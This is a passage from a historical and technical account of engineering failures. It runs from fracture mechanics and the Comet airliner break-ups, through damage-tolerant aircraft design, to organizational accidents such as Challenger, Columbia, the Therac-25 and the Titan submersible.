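2.5(*K*/σ_y)²,

where *K* is now the toughness and σ_y the yield stress. For the rocket casing, with a yield stress of 1,500 MPa, this is 4 mm. For ship steel with a toughness of 40 MPa√m and a yield stress of 240 MPa, it is about 69 mm, while many of the ships' plates were about 19 mm thick. In warm ship steel, which is tougher, the yielded zone can be as large as the crack itself. The calculation for the cold plate is therefore only a rough guide to what happened in the Liberty ships.

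In 1961 Wells proposed a method for these tougher steels. He had noticed that before a crack in them begins to run, its tip becomes blunt and its two faces move apart. He suggested that fracture starts when this opening reaches a critical size. While the yielded zone is still small, the opening is roughly

δ = *K*²/(*E*σ_y),

or about 0.03 mm for the cold ship plate. Once yielding has spread across the whole specimen, *K* no longer describes the stress near the crack, but an engineer can still measure the opening. To apply the result to a structure, Wells assumed that beyond yielding the opening grows in proportion to the overall stretching of the metal. Engineers later tested this on wide plates and used the results to draw a design curve, which told inspectors how large a flaw they could leave in a welded structure.

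## From the Comet to damage-tolerant aircraft, 1954 to 1988

Irwin's theory gives the length at which a crack runs through a plate, but an aircraft designer also needs to know how many flights a small crack takes to reach that length. Nobody could calculate this in 1954, when two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. In 1961 the American engineer Paul Paris published a law of crack growth. Designers and regulators did not build their rules around it until the late 1970s.

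### What designers knew in 1952

Aircraft engineers already knew that aluminium could fail by fatigue. In 1948 a fatigue crack caused a Martin 2-0-2 airliner to lose a wing over Minnesota, killing 37 people. Engineers had S-N curves, which grew out of Wöhler's axle tests and plot stress against number of cycles. But each point on a curve gives the life of a part under one repeated stress, and gusts of different sizes put a wing under many different stresses.

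Arvid Palmgren, a Swedish engineer working on ball bearings, had proposed a way to add up the damage in 1924, and Milton Miner of Douglas Aircraft tested the same idea on aluminium in 1945. If a part would break after *N*₁ cycles at one stress, then *n*₁ cycles at that stress use up *n*₁/*N*₁ of its life. By the Palmgren-Miner rule, the part breaks when

*n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + … = 1.

Suppose a wing part would last 10,000 cycles in strong gusts or 100,000 in mild ones, and each year it meets 500 strong gusts and 5,000 mild ones. Under Miner's rule, it uses up 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 of its life a year and should fail after ten years, when the sum reaches 1. In Miner's own tests, the sum at failure ranged from about 0.6 to 1.5. The rule also does not account for the order of the loads.

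By 1951 engineers were testing wings under repeated loads, but they worried less about cabins, because the pressure in a cabin rises and falls only once per flight. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to be strong enough for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times its working pressure and tested it to twice. The company believed that a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service, and the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements, agreed.

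### Elba and Naples

The Comet began carrying passengers in May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 per cent more than usual.

On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba about twenty minutes after leaving Rome, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services, and a committee looked for possible causes. It considered fire the most likely cause and had engineers modify the engines and many other parts. It also considered fatigue, but mainly in the wings, because De Havilland had recently put a section of cabin through 18,000 cycles of pressure, which seemed to rule out fatigue in the cabin.

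Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet, G-ALYY, broke up near Naples at a similar point in its climb from Rome, killing 21 people. The government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

### The fuselage in the tank

Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, decided to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence, so his staff put the fuselage of a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled both with water. They then pumped more water into the cabin to simulate each flight and bent the wings to simulate gusts.

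G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurized flights in service. After the equivalent of 1,830 more, its cabin tore open at the corner of an escape hatch. The total of 3,060 was less than a third of the 10,000 flights de Havilland had planned for. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurized flights and the Naples aircraft 900.

The investigators then attached strain gauges near the corners of the windows and hatches. They estimated a stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin under normal cabin pressure, and about 45,700 with the other known flight loads. The higher figure was 70 per cent of the stress at which the metal would break in a single pull. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but as an average over two or three inches of skin. The court's engineering advisers, who included the flutter specialist W. J. Duncan, warned against comparing De Havilland's figure directly with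 the investigators' estimates.

The cabin had a radius of 61.5 inches, and the skin around the windows was 0.036 inches thick. For a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, the hoop-stress formula for boilers gives an average stress of 8.25 × 61.5 ÷ 0.036 ≈ 14,000 pounds per square inch, ignoring the support from the frames. The openings raised the stress at the corner to three times that average.

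The tank test showed that fatigue was possible, but not that it had destroyed the Elba aircraft. Investigators dropped wooden models from a balloon to learn how the pieces would fall, and then searched further back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole. Cabin paint on the wings showed that the cabin had burst while the wings were still attached.

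Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, still had doubts, though he could not name another cause. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail after only about 1,000 flights if the average life was 3,000. The court replied that one test could not establish an average. Experience suggested that the longest-lived of a set of similar structures could last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, and the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of only 3.4.

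The court concluded that fatigue of the cabin had caused the Elba accident. It could give no definite answer for the Naples accident, where the wreckage lay too deep to salvage (Hansard, 1955). The court did not blame de Havilland for its design methods, which it considered good practice at the time.

### Where the cracks began

Neither the Elba crack nor the one in the tank test began at a passenger window, as the aviation consultancy Aerossurance points out in its article *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. Many accounts nonetheless say that the Comet failed because of its square passenger windows.

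| Fuselage | Pressurized flights and test cycles | Where the crack began |
|---|---|---|
| G-ALYP (Elba) | 1,290 | probably a bolt hole beside an aerial window in the roof |
| G-ALYY (Naples) | 900 | unknown |
| G-ALYU (first tank test) | 3,060 | corner of the forward escape hatch |
| G-ALYR (later tank test) | 5,248 at the first crack | rivet holes at the corners of windows and hatches |
| De Havilland's test section | 18,000 | a small defect in the skin at the corner of a window |

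*Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes the test of the Comet G-ALYR. The aircraft's passenger windows were 16.6 inches wide and 14 high, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches, so they were not exactly square. Cracks appeared at sixteen corners, all starting at countersunk rivet holes (holes with a sloping rim that lets the rivet lie flush) and none at the edge of an opening. The stress at the outer row of rivets was about 20,000 pounds per square inch, perhaps half the stress at the edge. But a sharp-edged hole might triple it locally to 60,000, which is more than the stress at the edge. These rivets held the reinforcement around the window, so attaching a part meant to strengthen the skin had created its weakest spots.

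Rounder windows would have reduced the stress but not eliminated fatigue cracking. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* shows a fuselage with rounded windows that also cracked from rivet holes under repeated pressure.

### Why de Havilland's own test was misleading

De Havilland's test section lasted about six times as long as G-ALYU. Before the fatigue test, the company had loaded the section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the section's long life to these overloads.

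The effect comes from yielding. Suppose the skin at a corner yields at 50,000 pounds per square inch. At normal pressure it carries 43,000. At double pressure an elastic calculation gives 86,000, but the metal stretches permanently and carries only 50,000. When the pressure drops to zero, the surrounding skin springs back and squeezes the stretched metal. The stress at the corner falls by 86,000, which leaves the metal there with 36,000 in compression.

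| Stress at the corner (pounds per square inch) | Cabin empty of pressure | Normal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Airline Comet | 0 | 43,000 tension |
| Test section after the overload | 36,000 compression | 7,000 tension |

The range is the same in both, but a crack grows mainly while tension pulls it open, so the crack in the test section would have grown much more slowly. The Palmgren-Miner rule gives the wrong answer here because it counts every overload as damage. The figures are only a rough guide, since real metal hardens as it stretches.

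Kobayashi and Terada, in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*, cite later experiments in which cracked specimens lasted four times as long when they were occasionally overloaded. They also blame the stiff wall that closed the end of the test section, because it would have made the skin stretch less. But the court's advisers said the wall could have made the section either stronger or weaker.

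Ordinary scatter could also account for part of the difference between two fuselages. But G-ALYR, which the investigators tested only at normal pressure, had cracks at all sixteen corners before 11,300 cycles, so 18,000 cycles was probably not typical of a Comet. By July 1956 British rules required manufacturers to fatigue-test a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

### Paris's law

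The tank tests gave the life of one fuselage. To apply the result to another aircraft, an engineer needed to calculate how fast a crack grows. Paris started working on cracks at Boeing in 1955, when the Comet accidents were still recent. He realized that Irwin's stress intensity, *K*, which describes the stresses around a crack's tip, might also govern how fast the crack grows under repeated loads.

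As the stress in a plate rises and falls by Δσ, the stress intensity at the tip rises and falls by

Δ*K* = Δσ√(π*a*),

where *a* is half the length of the crack. Paris proposed that the growth in each cycle depends on Δ*K* alone. A long crack under a small load should then grow as fast as a short crack under a large one, if Δ*K* is the same. Measurements from different laboratories, on aluminium sheets with different loads and crack lengths, fell close to a single curve when he plotted them this way. Over most of its length, the curve is a power law:

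d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*,

where d*a*/d*N* is the growth per cycle, and *C* and *m* are constants for the metal.

Three leading journals rejected the paper. Reviewers objected that Irwin's *K* comes from elastic theory, whereas a fatigue crack grows because the metal at its tip yields. Paris, Mario Gomez and William Anderson finally published it in 1961 in *The Trend in Engineering*, a University of Washington periodical. The measurements refuted the objection, though it was reasonable in principle. The yielded zone is usually so small that the elastic stresses around it determine what happens inside it.

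To find how long a crack takes to grow from *a*₀ to *a*₁, one adds up the cycles needed for each small step. For *m* = 3 the result is

*N* = 2(1/√*a*₀ − 1/√*a*₁) ÷ (*C*Δσ³π^1.5).

Take *C* = 10⁻¹⁰, with lengths in metres and stresses in MPa, and a stress that rises from zero to 100 MPa on each flight. For *a* to grow from 1 mm to 25 mm takes

2(31.6 − 6.3) ÷ (10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁶ × 5.57) ≈ 91,000 flights.

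At 25 mm, *K* reaches 28 MPa√m, about the toughness of some strong aluminium alloys, so the crack then runs.

Inspectors can use only part of this time. If they can reliably find the crack only once *a* reaches 5 mm, about 63,000 flights will have passed by then and 28,000 will remain. An inspection every 14,000 flights gives them two chances to find the crack before it spreads rapidly.

The same formula shows what a designer should worry about most:

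| Change to the example | Flights until the crack runs |
|---|---|
| None | 91,000 |
| Metal 41 per cent tougher, so that the crack runs at 50 mm | 98,000 |
| Crack starts at 0.5 mm | 138,000 |
| Stress range 20 per cent higher, so that the crack runs at 17 mm | 50,000 |

Tougher metal can withstand a longer crack before it breaks, but this adds little to a part's life because long cracks grow quickly. The initial size of the crack matters far more.

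Inspection could hardly have kept the Comet safe. In the test of G-ALYR, a half-inch crack at a passenger window took only 417 cycles to reach the point where it was about to run through the cabin. To have two chances of finding it, inspectors would have had to examine every window corner about every 200 flights. Atkinson and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the skin's life had gone by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long. They also noted that a crack in G-ALYU, under more realistic loads, had grown two to six times as fast.

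Paris's law is empirical, like Basquin's, but engineers can measure its constants on a small specimen and apply them to a crack in a part of a different shape. They cannot do this with an S-N curve. The law works less well for cracks shorter than about half a millimetre, and it does not account for the way overloads slow crack growth. *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* later used fracture mechanics to estimate the size of the defects from which the Comet's cracks had grown, which the investigators of 1954 could not have done.

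### From safe life to fail-safe

De Havilland had designed the Comet for a safe life of 10,000 flights, during which it expected no dangerous cracks. Engineers set a safe life by dividing the result of a fatigue test by a factor that allows for scatter and unknown loads. James (2014), a review of fatigue design, calls this more a "factor of uncertainty" than a factor of safety. Dividing G-ALYU's 3,060 flights by a factor of nine would have limited the Comet to 340 flights, or about five months of service at the rate the Elba aircraft flew.

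In the late 1950s airliner designers adopted fail-safe design, in which the other parts of a structure carry a broken part's load until an inspector finds the damage. In a fuselage, straps around the cabin can stop a long crack. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, by Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), reports the engineer Tom Swift's later analysis of the Comet. Swift found that its cabin could have survived a long, easily visible crack midway between the cutouts in its frames, but not one along the line of the cutouts, where there were no straps.

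The Comet was one reason for the change, and Wanhill and colleagues also mention other experience with early cracks. American rules from 1956 let a manufacturer show either that a structure had a safe life or that it was fail-safe. A manufacturer that chose fail-safe did not have to do a fatigue test.

The US Air Force learned about fatigue separately, from its B-47 bombers. It had approved them based on strength tests alone, and in March and April 1958 fatigue destroyed four, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. Engineers inspected and repaired more than 1,600 aircraft. The Air Force then began requiring full-scale fatigue tests but kept the safe-life approach.

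### The F-111 and the flaw that was already there

On 22 December 1969 an Air Force F-111 lost its left wing after 107 flying hours. The pilot was pulling about 3.5 g, less than half the load the wing was designed to withstand. Investigators found a flaw about 23 mm long and 6 mm deep in the steel fitting on which the wing pivoted. It had formed during manufacture, inspectors had missed it, and it had grown only slightly in flight before the steel broke.

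A safe life could not protect against this, because a fatigue test on a sound airframe gives no information about a flaw in a different one. The Air Force dealt with the existing F-111s by loading each aircraft on the ground at −40°C. Cold makes the steel less tough, so a dangerous flaw should break it during the test. If the cold reduced the toughness to 80 per cent and the test stress was 20 per cent above the greatest stress in flight, for example, the largest flaw that could survive would be

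(0.8/1.2)² = 0.44

of the size that would break the aircraft in flight. Engineers could then use crack-growth calculations to decide when to repeat the test. Telford had used proof loads to find bad bars, and fracture mechanics now made it possible to say how long a good result remained valid. Overloads were useful here for the same reason that they had been misleading for the Comet. The Air Force applied them to every aircraft that would fly, whereas de Havilland had applied them only to a test specimen.

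The F-111 accident and widespread cracking in the wings of the C-5A transport led the Air Force to issue damage-tolerance rules for new aircraft in 1974 and 1975. Designers now had to assume that a new aircraft already contained cracks. Where the design relied on slow crack growth, the assumed crack at the corner of a bolt hole was 1.27 mm. The crack had to take at least two inspection periods to become dangerous if inspectors could reach the part, and at least two design lifetimes if they could not.

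A crack takes about 78,000 flights to grow from 1.27 mm to 25 mm, using the constants above and ignoring the extra stress around the hole. A part that nobody could inspect would therefore qualify for a design life of half that, or 39,000 flights.

This method depends on Paris's law, or a similar law, to calculate how many flights it would take for an assumed flaw to grow to a dangerous size. The F-111 accident gave the Air Force a reason to make designers use that law, though it did not produce the law itself.

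### Lusaka, 1977

A Dan-Air Boeing 707 freighter lost its right tailplane on 14 May 1977 while approaching Lusaka, Zambia, and dived into the ground from about 800 feet. All six people on board died. The aircraft was 14 years old and had flown 47,621 hours, within its design goals of 20 years and 60,000 hours.

The tailplane was supposed to be fail-safe. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, Boeing had tested the tailplane of earlier 707s assuming that the most likely failure was in one of the lugs attaching it to the fuselage. For the later 300 series, Boeing replaced much of the aluminium top skin with stainless steel to make the tailplane stiffer. The crack began instead at a fastener hole in the top chord, the upper edge of the rear spar.

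The Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings* (2022) reports that nobody had fatigue-tested the 300 series tailplane, because neither American nor British rules required a test for a fail-safe structure. The scheduled inspections would probably have revealed a completely broken chord, but not a partly cracked one. Once the chord broke, the rest of the spar failed before the next inspection. A survey after the accident found cracks in the same part on 38 other aircraft, and a later fatigue test reproduced the failure.

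The structure therefore had a second load path, but there was not enough time for anyone to discover that this path was in use. In *Fracture of an Aircraft Horizontal Stabilizer*, Howard (1986) later used the accident report's data to estimate the chord's toughness and how much load had passed to the rest of the structure when the crack temporarily stopped.

In 1978, the FAA changed its rule for large airliners to require manufacturers to calculate how cracks would grow and base inspections on the result. Manufacturers could use a safe life only where damage tolerance was impractical, as in landing gear. The Lusaka accident shows why the rule was needed, but it probably did not prompt the change. The rule took effect in December 1978, two months before Wilkinson (1979) submitted *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* to the British government, and the Air Force had used similar principles since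 1974. The accident more clearly led aviation authorities to introduce additional inspections for old aircraft.

### Aloha 243, 1988

Aloha Airlines flew a Boeing 737 on short trips between the Hawaiian islands. By 28 April 1988 the aircraft had made 89,680 flights, although its cabin had not reached full pressure on some of them. During a climb that day, about 5.5 metres of the upper cabin tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant to her death, but the pilots landed safely.

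Boeing had glued and riveted together the overlapping sheets of the cabin skin. Where the glue was defective, moisture got in and separated the sheets, so the rivets had to carry the load that the glue should have shared. The countersunk rivet holes left a thin, sharp edge in the outer sheet, and cracks started at many holes in the same row.

Many short cracks can be more dangerous than one longer crack. Suppose 4 mm rivets are 25 mm apart, and a 6 mm crack has grown from each side of every hole. Each hole and its cracks take up 16 mm of every 25 mm of skin, leaving 9 mm to carry the load. The average stress there is 2.8 times the stress in the rest of the skin (25 ÷ 9). The metal between the holes can then tear in quick succession, even though an inspector would find no crack longer than 6 mm.

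Damage-tolerance calculations had usually modeled a single crack growing through otherwise sound metal. Boeing had fitted straps to redirect a long tear so that cabin air would escape through a limited opening, but the glue holding the straps had failed too.

Parts of the danger were known before the Aloha 243 accident, although the sociologist John Downer treats it as one that engineers could not reasonably have foreseen. Boeing had warned about these joints in 1972, 1974 and 1987, and the FAA had ordered inspections in 1987. Swift had described the danger of cracks at many sites less than a year before the accident. Wanhill and colleagues conclude that proper maintenance could have detected the cracks.

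The accident led to programmes for controlling corrosion and to research on how widespread cracking weakens a structure. Regulators also became less willing to let airlines keep an old aircraft flying indefinitely by inspecting and repairing it. In 2011 the FAA required a limit of validity for large airliners, based on full-scale fatigue tests that show when widespread cracking begins. This effectively restored the safe life as an outer limit on how long damage tolerance can be relied on.

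## Accidents whose lessons were about organizations, 1978 to 2025

Boeing first warned airlines about the joints in its 737 sixteen years before one tore open over Hawaii. By the time of the accident, sociologists were studying why organizations have accidents that they have the knowledge to prevent. In *Man-made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner drew on 84 official accident reports to argue that disasters usually have an incubation period. For months or years, events that conflict with people's beliefs about a danger build up, and nobody notices them or puts them together.

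In 1966, for example, a heap of coal waste slid onto a school at Aberfan, in Wales, and killed 144 people. Other heaps had slid before, and local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But warnings like these are easy to recognize afterwards. Turner studied only organizations that had disasters, so he could not say how many others had ignored similar warnings without harm.

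### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The Online Ethics Center's *Hyatt Regency Walkway Collapse* gives 114 deaths, while NIST (2011), whose predecessor agency investigated the collapse, gives 113.

The second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor walkway directly above it, as Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982), in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*, explain. In the original design, each steel rod ran from the roof through a beam of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam. To get the upper nut into place, workers would have needed a rod with screw thread along much of its length. The fabricator, Havens Steel, replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. If each walkway puts a load of *P* on a rod, the forces are:

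```
ORIGINAL DESIGN                 AS BUILT

     roof                           roof
      |                              |
      |  rod carries 2P              |  upper rod carries 2P
      |                              |
[4th-floor beam]                [4th-floor beam]
 nut carries P                   nut carries 2P
      |                                 |
      |  rod carries P                  |  lower rod carries P
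      |                                 |
[2nd-floor beam]                [2nd-floor beam]
 nut carries P                   nut carries P
```

The roof carries 2*P* in both designs. In the original, the lower walkway hangs directly from the rod, so the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only the fourth-floor walkway. After the change, the lower walkway hangs from the fourth-floor beam, so the same nut has to hold up both. It is as if two people were holding on to a rope and the lower one let go and held the other's legs instead.

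Investigators found that the original connection would have had only about 60 per cent of the strength the city's building code required, and doubling the load reduced this to about 30 per cent. The nut pulled through the bottom of the beam, which was a hollow box made of two steel channels welded together.

Anyone who had drawn the forces would have seen the problem. The Online Ethics Center dates the change to January and February 1979, during communications between Havens and the engineering firm, G.C.E. International. Havens said the engineers had approved the change by telephone, which they denied. The engineers then stamped drawings that showed two rods, without calculating the strength of the connection. They later lost their Missouri licences.

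### Challenger and the cold O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals had failed to hold back hot gas. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joint. When the rocket ignites, the pressure makes its casing bulge and opens a small gap, which the rubber must spring back quickly enough to fill. In the commission's tests, an O-ring at 75°F sprang back five times as fast as one at 30°F.

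Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, already suspected that cold was dangerous. The night before the launch, they advised against flying with the joints below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. They expected the joints to be at about 29°F. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, company executives and Marshall managers rejected their calls for a delay.

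The engineers had trouble proving their case because they looked mainly at flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights had taken place at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. The commission later plotted the undamaged flights as well:

| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

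(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300.

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line comes from the same data. The evidence was still a good reason to wait for warmer weather.

The commission concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognize the joint's flaw, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted the risk. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that they had mostly followed NASA's rules in coming to accept it. Gas first eroded an O-ring in flight in 1981, although the design allowed no erosion. Engineers tested a ring with nearly twice as much damage, found that it still sealed, and approved further flights. They then treated some erosion as normal and judged later damage against that standard. In April 1985 gas burned through one O-ring and damaged the second, but flights continued.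 Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized the reasoning behind these approvals. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had burned only a third of the way through the measured part of the ring. Feynman compared the ring to a beam designed not to crack, which has already failed to meet its design if a crack goes a third of the way through.

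Vaughan's account explains how careful people could approve each flight, but it doesn't fit everyone involved. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in July 1985 that the joint could cause a catastrophe. He had not come to see the damage as normal, so the accident also depended on who had the authority to stop a launch.

### Columbia as a test of the lesson

NASA redesigned the joint, added a third O-ring and heaters, and flew 110 more missions without another joint failure. It had more trouble retaining the organizational lesson. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and seven more astronauts died.

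Design rules required that the tank not shed debris that could hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the flights with usable pictures. Managers had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for military images of the wing, and managers turned them down. The engineers' computer model was based on tests with pieces of foam about one four-hundredth the size of the one that hit Columbia. After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece at a wing panel, making a hole about 16 inches across.

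The accident board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam", according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The board also saw many parallels with Challenger. Vaughan helped write the board's analysis, so its agreement with her theory is not independent evidence. But the record of accepted foam strikes is strong evidence, because her 1996 theory describes the events of 2003 quite well. NASA could not have used the theory to predict which of the shuttle's many accepted defects would be fatal.

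### The Therac-25

Familiarity with a fault also played a part in the accidents of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened. (This was the computer scientist Clark Turner, not the sociologist.)

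The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or direct a much stronger beam at a metal target to make X-rays. In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software missed part of the correction. The patient received the strong beam without the target in place, and the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". Operators saw so many harmless malfunction messages that they routinely pressed a key to continue.

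The manufacturer, AECL, had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, which contained the same error. But the Therac-20 had separate electrical safety devices, so when users made the same rapid change, it only blew a fuse. AECL left these devices out of the new machine and relied on the software, so the older machine's good record was weak evidence that the new one was safe. The builders at Aldershot had made a similar mistake when they copied a concrete frame without its load-bearing walls.

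A different error caused the last overdose, at Yakima, Washington. The program skipped a safety check whenever a counter was zero. The counter was one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero. On every 256th pass, the machine could therefore fire with a part in the wrong position.

AECL was slow to believe the reports. After an accident at Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, and it modified the Yakima machine in the same way. That December a patient at Yakima developed striped burns, but Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents had been explained.

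Good programming would have prevented these errors, but Leveson and Turner point out that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in specifying what the software should do. The evidence about AECL's management is incomplete because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that engineers were often putting even the remaining hardware backups under software control.

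### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better management cannot prevent some accidents. The book grew out of a study of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and it classified systems by two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next with little time or slack to intervene. Perrow thought that small failures in a system with both properties would occasionally combine into a disaster.

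He also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Operators need freedom to investigate unexpected interactions, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions immediately, and an organization cannot fully meet both needs.

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which seemed to operate safely despite serious hazards. They called these high-reliability organizations. Carrier crews set aside the normal hierarchy during landings, and even a junior sailor who notices a hazard can stop one. They train constantly, report their own errors and have several people watch the same operation.

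The two groups disagree most clearly about backups. Suppose a seal fails once in 1,000 uses. If a second, identical seal fails independently, both will fail together once in a million uses. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both seals, they will fail together about 11 times in a million. Challenger's second O-ring was in the same bulging joint as the first and just as cold. Backups can also make a system more complex, or make people less careful because they expect someone else to catch a mistake.

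The political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using records of the American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The sabotage alarm set off the wrong signal at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan found many such events and concluded that they supported Perrow. But no accidental nuclear war occurred, so a supporter of high-reliability theory can cite the same record as a success.

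Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. Frederick Wolf found in 2001 that more complex American oil refineries had more accidental releases, as Perrow would predict, though those refineries may also have had more equipment that could leak. But airlines became much safer even as their aircraft became more complex. The Berkeley researchers chose organizations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had failed, so they could not show which habits accounted for those records.

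Perrow's theory also covers fewer accidents than its fame suggests. He did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because a part that engineers already distrusted had failed in a way they had feared. The Hyatt walkway collapse was an even simpler failure. The high-reliability researchers offer more useful advice for cases like these, particularly about letting a junior person stop the work. At the Quebec Bridge, nobody had managed to stop the work in time.

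### Titan

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its builder, OceanGate, had used a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends, whereas other deep-diving submersibles usually have a sphere of steel or titanium. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) compares what OceanGate expected of the carbon-fibre design with what its tests found:

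| Event | Depth (metres) |
|---|---|
| Calculated implosion depth of the cylinder | about 7,500 |
| First one-third-scale model imploded | 2,800 |
| Second model, about to fail when OceanGate stopped the test | 2,500 |
| Pressure test of the finished hull | 4,200 |
| Dives to the Titanic, 13 in all | 3,840 |
| Last known depth on the final dive | 3,363 |

Both models had wrinkles in the carbon fibre. OceanGate changed its method and built the full-size cylinder from five one-inch layers glued together, but it never tested a cylinder of this kind to failure. The finished hull's pressure test went only 9 per cent deeper than the Titanic, while Telford had pulled the bars of the Menai Bridge to twice their working load. OceanGate also did not test how many dives the hull could survive, though its original goal had been 10,000.

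On 15 July 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it came up from its 80th dive. Strain gauges, which measure how much a material stretches or shrinks, recorded a sudden change. OceanGate plotted the readings against time and kept diving. When the investigators plotted them against depth, they saw that the hull had begun to respond differently near the surface. This suggested that some of the hull's layers had separated and that the pressure at depth was pushing them back together.

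Separated layers buckle more easily because a plate's resistance to bending depends on the cube of its thickness. The wreckage had split between layers one and two and between layers three and four, leaving thicknesses of 1, 2 and 2 inches. If these splits had run through the whole cylinder before the accident, the wall would have kept only

(1³ + 2³ + 2³) ÷ 5³ = 17/125 ≈ 14 per cent

of its bending stiffness. Investigators could not tell how far the second split had spread by then.

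OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations in January 2018, days after he reported visible defects in the Titan's first hull. Its first director of engineering refused to approve that hull after it cracked in 2019, and he soon lost his job too. The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion* reports that the chief executive, Stockton Rush, was involved in every part of the company, from finance to design. The case fits Turner's incubation period better than Vaughan's normalization of deviance, because several people recognized the danger and said so.

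But the accident was also partly technical. No recognized standard existed for carbon-fibre submersible hulls, and even a careful company could not have reliably calculated how many dives this one would survive. Engineers knew that separated layers cause buckling, and that they needed to test real cylinders because calculations assume a perfect shape. Before the Quebec Bridge collapse, the whole profession lacked tests of large steel columns, whereas OceanGate could have done the missing tests itself, or kept passengers out of the hull until it had.

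OceanGate's failure to test also limits what engineers can learn from the accident. The National Transportation Safety Board thinks the hull suffered further damage of unknown origin after dive 82, perhaps from freezing weather in storage or from being towed, and then buckled locally. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, instead describes damage that accumulated with each dive. According to gCaptain, the U.S. Coast Guard considered both the forward part of the hull and a glued joint at its front end as possible starting points of the implosion. The implosion destroyed the data from the last dive, and OceanGate had no test results from similar hulls against which investigators could check these explanations.

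## How accident investigators produce knowledge

The agencies that investigated the Titan could demand OceanGate's records, question witnesses under oath and examine the wreckage in a laboratory. Governments gave investigators these powers gradually, beginning with the railways.

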